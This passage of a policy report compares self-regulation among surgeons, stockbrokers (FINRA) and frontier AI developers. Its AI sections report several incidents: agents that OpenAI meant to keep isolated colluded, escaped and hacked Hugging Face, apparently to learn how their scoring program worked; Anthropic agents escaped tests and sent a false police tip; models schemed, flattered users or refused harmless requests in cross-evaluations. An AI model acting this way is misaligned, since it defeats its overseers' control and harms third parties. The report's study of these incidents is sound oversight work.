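Much of the disagreement comes from which patients the researchers counted. Dranove and colleagues point out that the earlier studies followed only patients who had the operation, so patients whom every surgeon refused did not affect the results. Surgeons could have become better at operating while refusing more of the patients who most needed surgery, in which case each side would be right about the group it studied.

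The evidence of harm is also limited, because it comes from only two states and depends on nothing else having changed heart care there at the same time. Pennsylvania's results cover only two years after publication, which may be too short for hospitals to improve. Heart attack patients accounted for only about a quarter of elderly people's bypass operations, so the effect on other patients is less certain.

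Keeping the scores private would reduce the temptation to refuse patients, but it might also reduce the pressure to improve. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) concludes from later research that both effects appear only when scores are public. INPO's private grades may be an exception because its members have other reasons to care about them and a plant cannot raise its grade by refusing to run its most difficult reactor.

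### Remedies and their side effects

A hospital can keep competitors from misusing peer review by sending contested cases to specialists from another region, who have nothing to gain from the result. Outside review matters most in towns like Astoria, where nearly every local doctor is a colleague or competitor of the person under review. However, outside experts cost money and know less about local conditions. A state could also let an independent official overturn unfair decisions. The Supreme Court found that nobody in Oregon had that power.

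The punishment for hospitals that don't report penalties should be one the government is willing to use. By November 2008, no hospital had ever lost its immunity for failing to report. Taking immunity away would also expose honest reviewers to lawsuits, which could lead to fewer reviews. A fine would avoid that. In 1999, the Citizen Advocacy Center, a group that works on the oversight of health professionals, proposed a model state law with fines of up to $1,000 a day for each unreported penalty. The law would also require the head of every hospital to file a yearly list of penalties or declare that there had been none, so anyone who hid a penalty would have to make a false statement.

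Abolishing the 30-day threshold would stop hospitals from choosing 29-day suspensions, but it would also let a hostile competitor leave a permanent mark on a doctor's record with a one-day suspension. It would therefore be safer to abolish the threshold only after outsiders had taken over the contested cases. Neither fines nor a lower threshold would have much effect on a hospital like Redding, which had no penalties to report because it never imposed any. Finding such cases requires inspectors who can read patients' records and do not depend on the hospital's income.

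The best remedy for surgeons avoiding hard cases is to change which patients the score counts. If a hospital's score covers everyone who arrives with a heart attack, refusing to operate on a patient no longer removes that patient from the figures. Pennsylvania later published results for heart attack patients as well. This kind of score is harder to manipulate, but it reflects the work of the whole hospital, so it is less useful to a patient choosing a surgeon.

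## Stockbrokers: an industry body that can expel, and firms that hire the expelled

American stockbrokers have less privacy than doctors. A doctor who leaves a hospital under suspicion can sometimes keep a clean record, and patients can't look up doctors in the national data bank. BrokerCheck, a public website run by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), lists complaints, penalties and dismissals on each broker's record. FINRA can also bar a broker from working for any of its member firms.

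FINRA is a *self-regulatory organisation*, an industry-run or industry-funded body that makes rules for its members and punishes breaches, often under state supervision. With limited exceptions, federal law forbids a firm to trade securities unless it belongs to a registered association, and the law firm Shumaker (2025) notes that FINRA is the only one.

According to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a $1.3 billion budget funded by industry fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency with an only slightly larger budget, supervises FINRA. The SEC requires most of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry, approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

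### From a complaint to a bar

Eric Smith founded a financial company in 1998 and ran it as chairman and chief executive. One of its subsidiaries belonged to FINRA, but Smith never registered himself, because he thought this would keep him outside FINRA's jurisdiction. According to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026), he managed three debt offerings at the subsidiary and told its representatives to sell the bonds. The documents for the last offering contained false or misleading statements about the company's finances, and four investors put in $130,000.

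FINRA learned of this from a routine examination and from investors' complaints. It charged Smith with securities fraud and other breaches, ordered him to repay the $130,000 and barred him from associating with any member firm. The SEC upheld the penalties. Smith then argued before the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that a private body could not discipline someone who had never joined it. He lost in 2026 because the law also covers people who control a member firm.

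For formal cases like this one, FINRA's *Sanction Guidelines* (2022) suggest a range of penalties for each kind of offence. Lesser breaches may bring only a cautionary letter, according to FINRA's website. Under the guidelines, the panel hearing a formal case should normally increase the penalty for repeat offenders, up to barring an individual or expelling a firm. It considers earlier penalties and, for individuals, past settlements with customers. An old, isolated offence counts for less.

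These are graduated sanctions, but a panel can go straight to a bar if the offence is serious enough. Brokers who ignore FINRA's requests for information are usually barred, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Looking for Leniency From FINRA?* (2018), and a clean record does not reduce the penalty. The guidelines state that a penalty should be "more than a cost of doing business", unlike the day-care fine in Haifa. If an offender can't afford to pay, the panel can reduce the fine or allow instalments. It can also order a firm to hire an independent consultant, stop opening new accounts or supervise a particular broker more closely.

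Escalating penalties require a complete record, but brokers can get complaints removed from theirs, a process FINRA calls expungement. A broker obtains an order from arbitrators and asks a court to confirm it. Removal is fair when a complaint was false or named the wrong person, but a customer who has received a settlement has little reason to oppose it. Once the complaint is gone, a second offence can look like a first, as it does when a doctor serves short suspensions at several hospitals. Future employers lose the warning, and researchers who rely on BrokerCheck will undercount misconduct.

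### What happens to advisers after misconduct

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used BrokerCheck to study about 1.2 million people registered with FINRA between 2005 and 2015, whom they call financial advisers. They counted six of BrokerCheck's 23 categories of events as misconduct, including criminal convictions, regulators' penalties, dismissals after allegations, and disputes that ended in a settlement or an award to the customer. They did not count complaints that customers withdrew or lost. Some of the advisers counted had probably done nothing wrong, because a firm may settle a weak complaint to avoid legal costs, but the median settlement was $40,000, a large sum to pay over a baseless claim.

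About 7 per cent of advisers had misconduct on their record, and 0.6 per cent added a new case each year. In the 2017 version of the study, Egan and colleagues tested whether this could be bad luck. Advisers stayed in the data for another 3.6 years on average after a first case. If misconduct struck at random, the share with a second case would be

1 − (1 − 0.006)^3.6 ≈ 2 per cent

The actual share was 27 per cent. An adviser with a record was five times as likely as the average adviser to have a new case in a given year, and the difference remained among colleagues at the same firm in the same county. Some of these second cases may be late paperwork from the first, but probably not all, because advisers with a record still had new cases at more than twice the normal rate nine years later. Medical malpractice claims are about as frequent but much more evenly spread, and more than half of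 doctors face one at some point. A single case against an adviser is therefore a better warning of further cases than a single claim against a doctor.

An early draft by Egan and colleagues gives the clearest figures for what happened to advisers' jobs in the following year:

| Outcome by the following year | Advisers with new misconduct | Other advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Left their firm | 48% | 19% |
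| Found another job in the industry, as a share of those who left | 44% | 52% |
| Left the industry | 27% | 9% |

Firms punish misconduct, and were more likely to part with an adviser whose customers received larger payments. But nearly three-quarters of the advisers with misconduct records were still in the industry a year later, and those who had lost their jobs were only slightly less likely to find new jobs than advisers who had left with clean records.

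Their new employers tended to be smaller and less sought after, and employed more advisers with misconduct on record. Firms that hired more of these advisers were also less likely to dismiss people for new misconduct.

Advisers who change jobs may differ from those who stay, so the researchers also looked at firms that had closed, where everyone had to find new work. Advisers with recent misconduct were 16 percentage points less likely than their colleagues to find another job in the industry within a year. Again, those who found one tended to join smaller firms with more past misconduct.

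### How lenient firms undo strict firms' penalties

Strict and lenient brokerages follow the same FINRA rules but disagree about how much past misconduct to tolerate. A strict firm dismisses an adviser to protect its reputation, so it does not need to persuade competitors to share the cost. A lenient firm can then hire the same adviser, perhaps for lower pay.

This reduces the penalty an adviser expects. Suppose being shut out of the industry would cost him $200,000, while moving to a lenient firm would cost him $30,000 in lower pay. If dismissal always meant exclusion, *S* in the deterrence condition would be $200,000. With a 44 per cent chance of being rehired, it falls to about $125,000 (0.56 × $200,000 + 0.44 × $30,000). Strict firms would then have to catch misconduct 60 per cent more often to deter him as much as certain exclusion would.

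Advisers who had committed misconduct joined firms that paid almost $15,000 a year less than the firms their former colleagues joined. This figure compares average pay across firms, so it doesn't prove that offenders accept less than others doing the same job. The pay data came from a survey of only 75 firms, though most were large. If lenient firms do pay offenders less, each dismissal by a strict firm adds to the cheap staff they can hire.

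As a result, misconduct is concentrated in a few firms and counties. More than one in seven advisers at Oppenheimer & Co. had a misconduct record, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. In some counties in Florida and California, the figure was roughly one in five. In the early draft, it was about one in seven at UBS Financial Services and one in 70 at UBS Securities, although the two companies have the same parent.

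The difference in customers probably explains part of this. UBS Financial Services advises households, while UBS Securities deals mainly with institutions, which can check an adviser's history. Egan and colleagues found more misconduct at firms that served ordinary investors, and in counties with many elderly or less educated people. They suggest that some firms specialise in customers who don't know BrokerCheck exists or can't interpret it, while others attract careful customers by avoiding misconduct. Publicity therefore has the least effect on the firms that most need restraining. But institutions may also deal with problems privately, which would leave fewer complaints on the record.

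FINRA could make lenient hiring less attractive by requiring more firms to supervise rehired offenders closely, since the hiring firm would have to pay for the supervision. It could also bar more offenders from the industry. Either measure would hold lenient firms to a stricter norm, which strict firms can't do by dismissing people.

### What compulsory membership solves

A broker that left FINRA would have to close its securities business, so a firm that dislikes a rule has to obey it, get it changed or leave the industry. Chemical companies, by contrast, could leave Responsible Care and keep making chemicals, and even INPO relies mainly on an insurer to keep its members.

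Compulsory membership also means that willing firms need not fear a rival staying out, as players in Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl's game did. The body can punish every member, whereas Han and colleagues' commitment scheme can punish only those that volunteered to be safe.

But the law only stops firms from leaving the association. Advisers can still move between members, and the rehiring that Egan and colleagues measured was all among people registered with FINRA. A compulsory body sets a minimum standard, but members can still be as strict or as lenient as they like above it.

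### Capture, delay and the courts

Critics of self-regulation worry that large members will write rules to suit themselves. In 1994, a scandal broke over Nasdaq dealers who avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit on each trade high. Thomas reports that the SEC responded by requiring more diverse governing boards, with seats for the public. Complex rules can also favour large members, because a small brokerage spreads the cost of compliance over fewer customers.

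FINRA changes its rules faster than Congress changes laws. Minor amendments take effect immediately, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. A full revision often takes a few months. Punishing a breach can take much longer. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, which campaigns against the power of federal agencies, has taken up the case of Frank Black, a North Carolina broker. According to the group's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026), FINRA took four years to impose penalties of more than $70,000, and the SEC spent another four on his appeal. Two more years passed while FINRA reprocessed part of the case and the SEC decided a second appeal.

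Black's lawsuit is one of several that question whether FINRA's powers are constitutional. The Alliance argues that FINRA can't punish people as a government would while claiming the freedom of a private company. In its view, FINRA owes the accused constitutional protections such as a jury trial if it is part of the government, and officials must supervise it far more closely if it is private.

The courts have so far accepted parts of this argument:

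- **Expulsion.** In November 2024, the federal appeal court in Washington, D.C., temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court treated expulsion differently from other penalties because the firm would have to close its securities business and could not undo the damage if it later won, as Notice & Comment, a Yale law blog, explains. The Supreme Court declined to take the case on 2 June 2025. FINRA proposed a change to its expulsion rules the same day, according to Carlton Fields' *FINRA Raises Curtain on Limits to Membership Expulsion and Denial*. Alpine's broader claims are still before a lower court.
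- **Jury trials.** Smith also claimed a right to a jury, citing a 2024 Supreme Court ruling against the SEC's own in-house trials. The Sixth Circuit would not decide the point because he had not raised it with the SEC first, but the majority wrote that he "may well have been entitled" to one. In July 2026 the court declined to rehear the case, reports Bantz (2026), in *6th Circ. Won't Rehear Mark Cuban-Backed FINRA Challenge*. In October a penalised broker asked the Supreme Court to consider FINRA's in-house fines, according to Corso (2026), in *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*.

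These rulings leave FINRA in place, but they suggest that an industry body will need a government agency to review its most severe penalties before they take effect, and perhaps a jury for some cases. Both requirements would slow punishment. The Supreme Court had similarly insisted on real state supervision of hospital peer review in *Patrick v. Burget*.

### A FINRA for AI

Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, proposes a similar body for AI. Congress would create a new agency and require every developer above certain thresholds of, for example, computing power or revenue to join a self-regulatory organisation under that agency. He suggests giving this role to the Frontier Model Forum, the association of leading AI developers. Its members would fund it, and each would have a seat on its board alongside independent directors. Their safety staff could help write the technical rules.

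In Thomas's example, a developer whose model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk would have to run further tests before releasing it. If the developer released it without doing so, the organisation could suspend the model and impose fines, or in extreme cases bar the developer from operating. The agency would have the final say over rules and penalties, and could sue if the organisation did nothing.

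An Effective Altruism Forum post by a user called Mark repeats much of Thomas's text, so it adds little independent support. Mark acknowledges that many details of how to adapt and govern such a body are still missing. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and AI companies have proposed their own plans.

Compulsory membership would work well in AI too, and may matter more there than in finance. A lenient brokerage mostly harms its own customers, but a single lenient AI developer could cause a catastrophe, so a scheme that misses one company might fail completely. American law can reach foreign developers only if they want American customers. Inspection should also be easier in AI. Thomas points out that the fraudster Bernie Madoff could hide among thousands of brokerages, whereas an AI body would have perhaps a dozen members to watch.

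Expulsion would work less well for AI developers than for brokerages. If FINRA expels one of 3,000 brokerages, customers can easily find another. If an AI body barred one of a dozen developers, many businesses would lose a product they rely on, and the remaining developers would gain its customers. Officials would hesitate to approve that, so the company might not take the threat seriously. Narrower penalties like FINRA's look more useful, such as suspending one model, stopping a company from taking new customers, or making its chief executive certify that it has fixed a fault.

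Having so few members also makes it hard to find impartial judges. FINRA can look among thousands of firms for people who don't compete with the accused. On Thomas's board, every company representative would work for a rival, as did the Astoria Clinic doctors who judged Timothy Patrick. Independent directors should therefore decide individual cases, even if company staff help write the rules. The organisation might also hesitate to confront a company that threatened to withhold its fees, since a dozen companies paying equal shares would each provide about 8 per cent of the budget. Congress could reduce this risk by making the fees legally enforceable.

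Thomas thinks established companies would gain little by writing rules to keep out newcomers, because the cost of computing already keeps most of them out. They could still favour tests that their own models pass easily, or requirements that suit their way of working and not a rival's. With so few members, two or three companies might be enough to steer a committee.

The biggest difference is that brokerages agree more than AI developers do on what the rules should forbid. Almost every brokerage accepts that lying to investors is wrong, even if it hires people who have done so. AI developers disagree about how dangerous their models are and which precautions work, so a compulsory body would impose its board's estimate of the risk on everyone, including a company with good evidence that the estimate is wrong. A faster procedure for minor changes, like FINRA's, would help, since the body could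 revise a test within weeks if incidents showed it was too strict or too lax.

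## How AI developers have judged and penalised each other so far

*Frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have no equivalent of FINRA to fine or bar them. They have criticised each other in public and tested each other's models, and outside groups have graded the companies. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. The aftermath is the best evidence so far of the consequences a developer faces after a serious incident.

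### Rival researchers criticise xAI

In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released its Grok 4 model without a *system card*, the report in which developers usually describe a model's abilities, dangers and safety tests. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless" and said it broke with other major developers' practice, according to Nolan (2025) in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. An earlier version of Grok had just praised Adolf Hitler in public, and xAI apologised. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor, "but it's not about competition", as quoted by Al-Sibai in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible*.

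The critics could appeal to a norm that xAI had accepted in May 2024, when it joined other developers at a summit in Seoul in promising to be open about its models' abilities and risk assessments. But OpenAI, one of the critics' employers, had itself released models before publishing their system cards. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

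On 20 August, xAI published the model card for Grok 4 that outsiders had wanted, along with a framework for managing risk. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), versions of the model answered 60 and 71 per cent of questions correctly on a test of practical virology, compared with 22 per cent for human experts. xAI reported adding filters to stop the model from helping with biological and chemical weapons. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from the AI Lab Watch blog, claims that Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards when it came out in July. A week after xAI announced the filters, the model still answered a request for instructions to make a nerve agent, though it soon stopped.

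In the framework, xAI (2025) set two conditions for releasing a model. The model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and should lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares its answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living mammoths.

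Grok 4, then xAI's newest model, lied 43 per cent of the time, so it already met the second condition. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time. The company argued that this was not a serious concern in a model meant for programming, although the framework made no such exception. AI Lab Watch also objects that a model's willingness to lie on request is almost no evidence of whether it might pursue goals of its own.

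The criticism may have hastened publication, but xAI had already released a draft framework in February 2025 and said that a new version would follow within three months. The law probably explains some of its later changes. In a replacement framework dated 31 December 2025, xAI (2025) said it was complying with a Californian law on AI transparency, and in June 2026 xAI (2026) adopted terms from the European Union's code of practice.

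xAI has continued to publish safety tests, including those in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). In its card for the later Grok 4.5, however, xAI described the main purpose as detailing what the model could do.

Rivals can see whether a company publishes a report more easily than they can see how it treats staff who raise concerns. In its August framework, xAI promised to protect employees who reported breaches. A former engineer, Devin Kim, alleges that xAI fired him the next month, shortly before he was due to present safety problems to its leaders. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that he is suing the company, but his allegation is unproven.

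### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's public models. They published the results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that each company used the other's API, which businesses use to build a model into their own products. Each also relaxed some external safety filters that would have interfered with the tests. They showed each other their findings before publication to reduce the risk of misunderstandings.

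Anthropic used a version of its model Claude to play a user and draw other models into long, invented scenarios. The scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Claude also did the scoring, usually without knowing which model it was judging. Anthropic's researchers reached several conclusions:

- OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models overall, though it refused more harmless requests.
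- Two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than Anthropic's to help with clearly harmful requests, including plans for terrorist attacks.
- All the models except o3 had some trouble with *sycophancy*, or excessive agreement with users. In extreme cases, models encouraged people who appeared to be delusional.

In OpenAI's tests of *scheming*, in which a model pursues an aim deceptively, reasoning models had both the highest and the lowest rates, and the average was below 25 per cent, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* Claude models did well at prioritising the right instructions when instructions conflicted. VentureBeat reports that both companies found reasoning models better at resisting attempts to talk them out of their safety rules.

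A company that designs the tests and uses its own model as the judge can easily make a rival look bad. Anthropic's finding that o3 was at least as safe as its own models is some evidence that Anthropic did not do this. Bowman and colleagues warn against precise comparisons, because Anthropic knew its own models better and had more access to them. Anthropic's researchers could not use tests that required reading a model's private reasoning, and their tools did not work with OpenAI's most advanced reasoning model, o3-pro.

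The findings probably did OpenAI little harm. By the time they appeared, it had launched GPT-5, which OpenAI (2025) described as much less sycophantic. Neither company could delay the other's releases, require it to fix a fault, or return to check that it had, as INPO's inspectors can. Each also needed the other's permission to run the tests, so each had a reason not to write anything too hostile.

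The exercise did not become routine. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two companies were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models, under which neither would keep the other's data. A binding agreement could make it harder for a company to end the tests when it disliked the results. But the proposal does not cover unreleased models, which can do damage while a company is still testing them.

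### Grades from outside groups

Outsiders first judged developers largely by the companies' own promises. In July 2023, several companies promised the Biden White House that they would publish reports on major new models that were more powerful than all existing ones. Nolan judged Grok 4 against that promise and the later one from Seoul, though xAI had joined only the second.

A promise is useful for this purpose only if it is specific. In the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, says the 2023 commitments contained guidelines on testing and transparency. She says the safety accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 contains none.

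The best-known rating, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), has its own criteria and covers companies whether or not they have promised anything. For the July 2026 edition, the institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey it sent them. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

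The Future of Life Institute's scorecard uses the American scale, on which an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0:

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D | B− |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | F | D |
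| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | F | D |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | D− |

The companies did better at publishing information than at existential safety, meaning plans for keeping control of far more capable AI. This may be partly because publishing a document takes much less work than solving a research problem.

A one-step change in grade can mean very little. A C+ normally starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02 points. If the seven experts' scores counted equally, one expert could have restored the C+ by scoring OpenAI 0.14 points higher. Larger gaps, such as the one between Google DeepMind and Meta, are less likely to depend on one expert's opinion.

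The grades also reflect a particular view of how companies should behave. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged in the July 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index* that the index rewarded self-governance and information sharing, which are less common among Chinese companies. It added that China already regulated advanced AI, so companies there relied less on voluntary measures. A Chinese developer may therefore receive a poor grade for not promising something that its government already requires.

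Changes clearly caused by a poor grade are hard to find. Meta received an F in the first index, in 2024, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum. By July 2026, Meta had published a more detailed safety framework and risen to fourth place. But deadlines under American and European law were approaching, and other companies also updated their frameworks.

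xAI fell from fourth place to seventh despite publishing several documents. The reviewers found no rule linking its test results to decisions about releasing a model, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Press coverage may have more influence than grades do. When the institute examined companies' policies on whistleblowing in 2025, only OpenAI had published its full policy, and it had done so after journalists revealed how severely it restricted criticism by former staff.

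The institute also tells each company how to raise its score "with relatively modest effort". This gives companies an achievable target, but it may encourage them to work on whatever the index measures, as some heart surgeons did when New York published their death rates. For example, a company can write a whistleblowing policy in a week without becoming more willing to hear complaints.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

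In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that can carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the break-in. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be learning how the test's scoring program worked.

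Hugging Face revealed on 16 July that it had been attacked. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during one of its tests. Rivals could not have found the problem through the kind of cross-testing done in 2025, which covered only public models.

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, was in a weak position to demand that OpenAI be punished, because its models had also escaped from internal tests and hacked other companies, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*.

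### What OpenAI paid afterwards

Both companies penalised themselves. OpenAI put a two-week pause on some of the training for models it planned to release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Fortune (2026) attributes the pauses partly to growing concern within the industry.

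Delay seriously hurts a company in a race, but these pauses were weaker than a peer sanction would be, because each company decided what to stop and when to start again. Both also paused during the same summer, so each lost less ground to the other than it would have by stopping alone.

METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, published reports on the attack the same day OpenAI did. This gave outsiders more than OpenAI's own account to rely on, much as public letters did in the dispute over the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the breach, Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

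The FTC also confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers over possible dangers to consumers. Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The later incidents may have widened the investigation or made it more urgent.

Staff put pressure on the companies too. In July, employees of leading developers signed a petition asking the American government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports more than 1,100 signatures and Fortune more than 1,300. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and urged other researchers to reconsider their work. David Robinson, a leader on OpenAI's safety team, also left and later criticised the White House accord as "no substitute for hard law". Neither resignation is clear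 evidence of a penalty for the break-in, because Coxon did not work for OpenAI and both men were worried about much more than one incident.

Any commercial penalty is difficult to see. In August, The Business Times put OpenAI's annual revenue rate at more than $40 billion. On 29 September, Axios reported a rate of nearly $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Neither figure is audited, and the two reports may not have measured the same thing. Even if they did, OpenAI released a new flagship model in September and might have grown faster without the attack. Revenue can also rise while some users leave, if the remaining customers spend more.

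An event study can't separate these effects, because OpenAI's shares did not trade publicly at the time. Researchers could check whether the news moved the share prices of listed competitors such as Google and Meta. The British evidence from Armour and colleagues gives one reason to expect a small commercial loss, since the attack's direct victim was another company and most of OpenAI's customers lost nothing.

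Some of the legal consequences have spread across the industry. In November 2026, four non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI under California's unfair competition law. They cited AI-assisted cyberattacks and asked a judge to stop all five companies from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. If shared reputation makes one developer's incidents this damaging to the others, they have a reason to police that developer.

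So far, though, sanctions by rivals have caused none of these losses. Developers have instead endorsed calls for a slower pace, and three of them are planning a standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

The aftermath also gave people reasons to keep quiet. In October, three OpenAI researchers said that the company had fired them and that "fear and unclear rules" were holding back safety work. OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information. That month, Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that its agents had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website in Philadelphia. The White House responded that reporting and repairing such incidents was "not optional". Unlike pilots who report honest mistakes, AI companies and their staff mostly do not know in advance what protection they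 will get if they come forward.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Competition can also lead a careful company to lower its own safety norm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to add specified safeguards or pause if a model reached a specified level of danger. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

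Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites a further reason from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. He said the promise had created enormous pressure to declare that a model lacked dangerous abilities, because the alternative was a very expensive delay. He did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

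As with protected reporting in aviation, removing the penalty may lead a company to test more honestly. But it also removes the action the tests were supposed to trigger, and an accurate warning is of limited use if the company carries on as before.

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause, and that some companies made their safeguards depend on what competitors did. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), this suggests that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had built a lasting alternative. Anthropic still ranked first in the index despite breaking its best-known promise.

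A clause under which a company relaxes its safeguards when a rival does could in theory act as a sanction, as in Han and colleagues' commitment scheme. But it would not deter a confident rival that considers those safeguards pointless.

The clause can also lead other companies to adopt one company's lower safety standard. Suppose four developers each promise to keep a safeguard unless a competitor releases an equally capable model without it. If a fifth developer releases such a model, all four may drop the safeguard, even though none of them has changed its mind about the danger. The same could happen if they only suspect a rival of skipping the safeguard. A safer clause would require an outsider to confirm the rival's conduct, and would let the others relax only the safeguard that the rival dropped.

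Laws that require companies to follow their own policies do not prevent any of this. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but lets them decide most of its content. Gallagher, whose campaign group the Midas Project monitors these policies, says that Anthropic published a separate and much thinner document to satisfy the law. The maximum fine for a violation is $1 million. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was about $20 billion a year in early 2026, a rate at which it would earn $1 million in 26 minutes.

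Even a clear promise by an AI developer can lead to an argument that nobody has the authority to settle, whereas at FINRA a panel would decide what a disputed rule meant. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as highly capable at hacking. Critics said that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards in case the model acted against its developers' intentions. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no reliable way to measure.

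### Cutting off a rival's access

A developer could put much more pressure on another company by refusing to supply its models, as airlines can with unregistered partners. No well-documented case exists of one developer doing this to another for safety reasons. Anthropic restricted OpenAI's access to Claude in 2025, but SQ Magazine reports that the reason was a violation of Anthropic's terms of service. The two companies still published their safety tests of each other's models that August.

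Microsoft came closer to a safety sanction when it offered Grok 4 to its cloud customers. It warned in the model's listing that, in its own tests, it had found Grok 4 less aligned than other models it offered directly, with a higher risk of harmful content. The warning could steer careful customers towards a competing model, but Microsoft still made Grok 4 available to anyone who accepted the risk.

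Withdrawing a model would have a limited effect on a frontier developer, which can usually use its own instead. It would do more harm to a smaller company whose product depended on the model. The developer that withdrew it would also struggle to show that safety was the real reason, particularly if it gained the other company's customers.

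## Plans for an AI standards body, and the antitrust objection

A company that cuts off a rival on its own will struggle to prove that it acted for safety. If several developers set up a common body to judge breaches, its decisions might look less self-interested. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning one, but American antitrust law limits what competitors can agree to do to each other, even for safety. In September 2026, customers sued four developers over an alleged agreement to slow down.

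### From a government-backed plan to a private one

The plan began with an essay that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published in July 2026. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, he proposed a US-led standards body, modelled on FINRA, that would test advanced models before release. The government would oversee the body, the industry would fund it, and independent experts and representatives of open-source developers would staff it.

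Bloomberg reported that month that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was considering a similar agency under the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House drafted an executive order, but it did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach agreement within the industry before the government took part.

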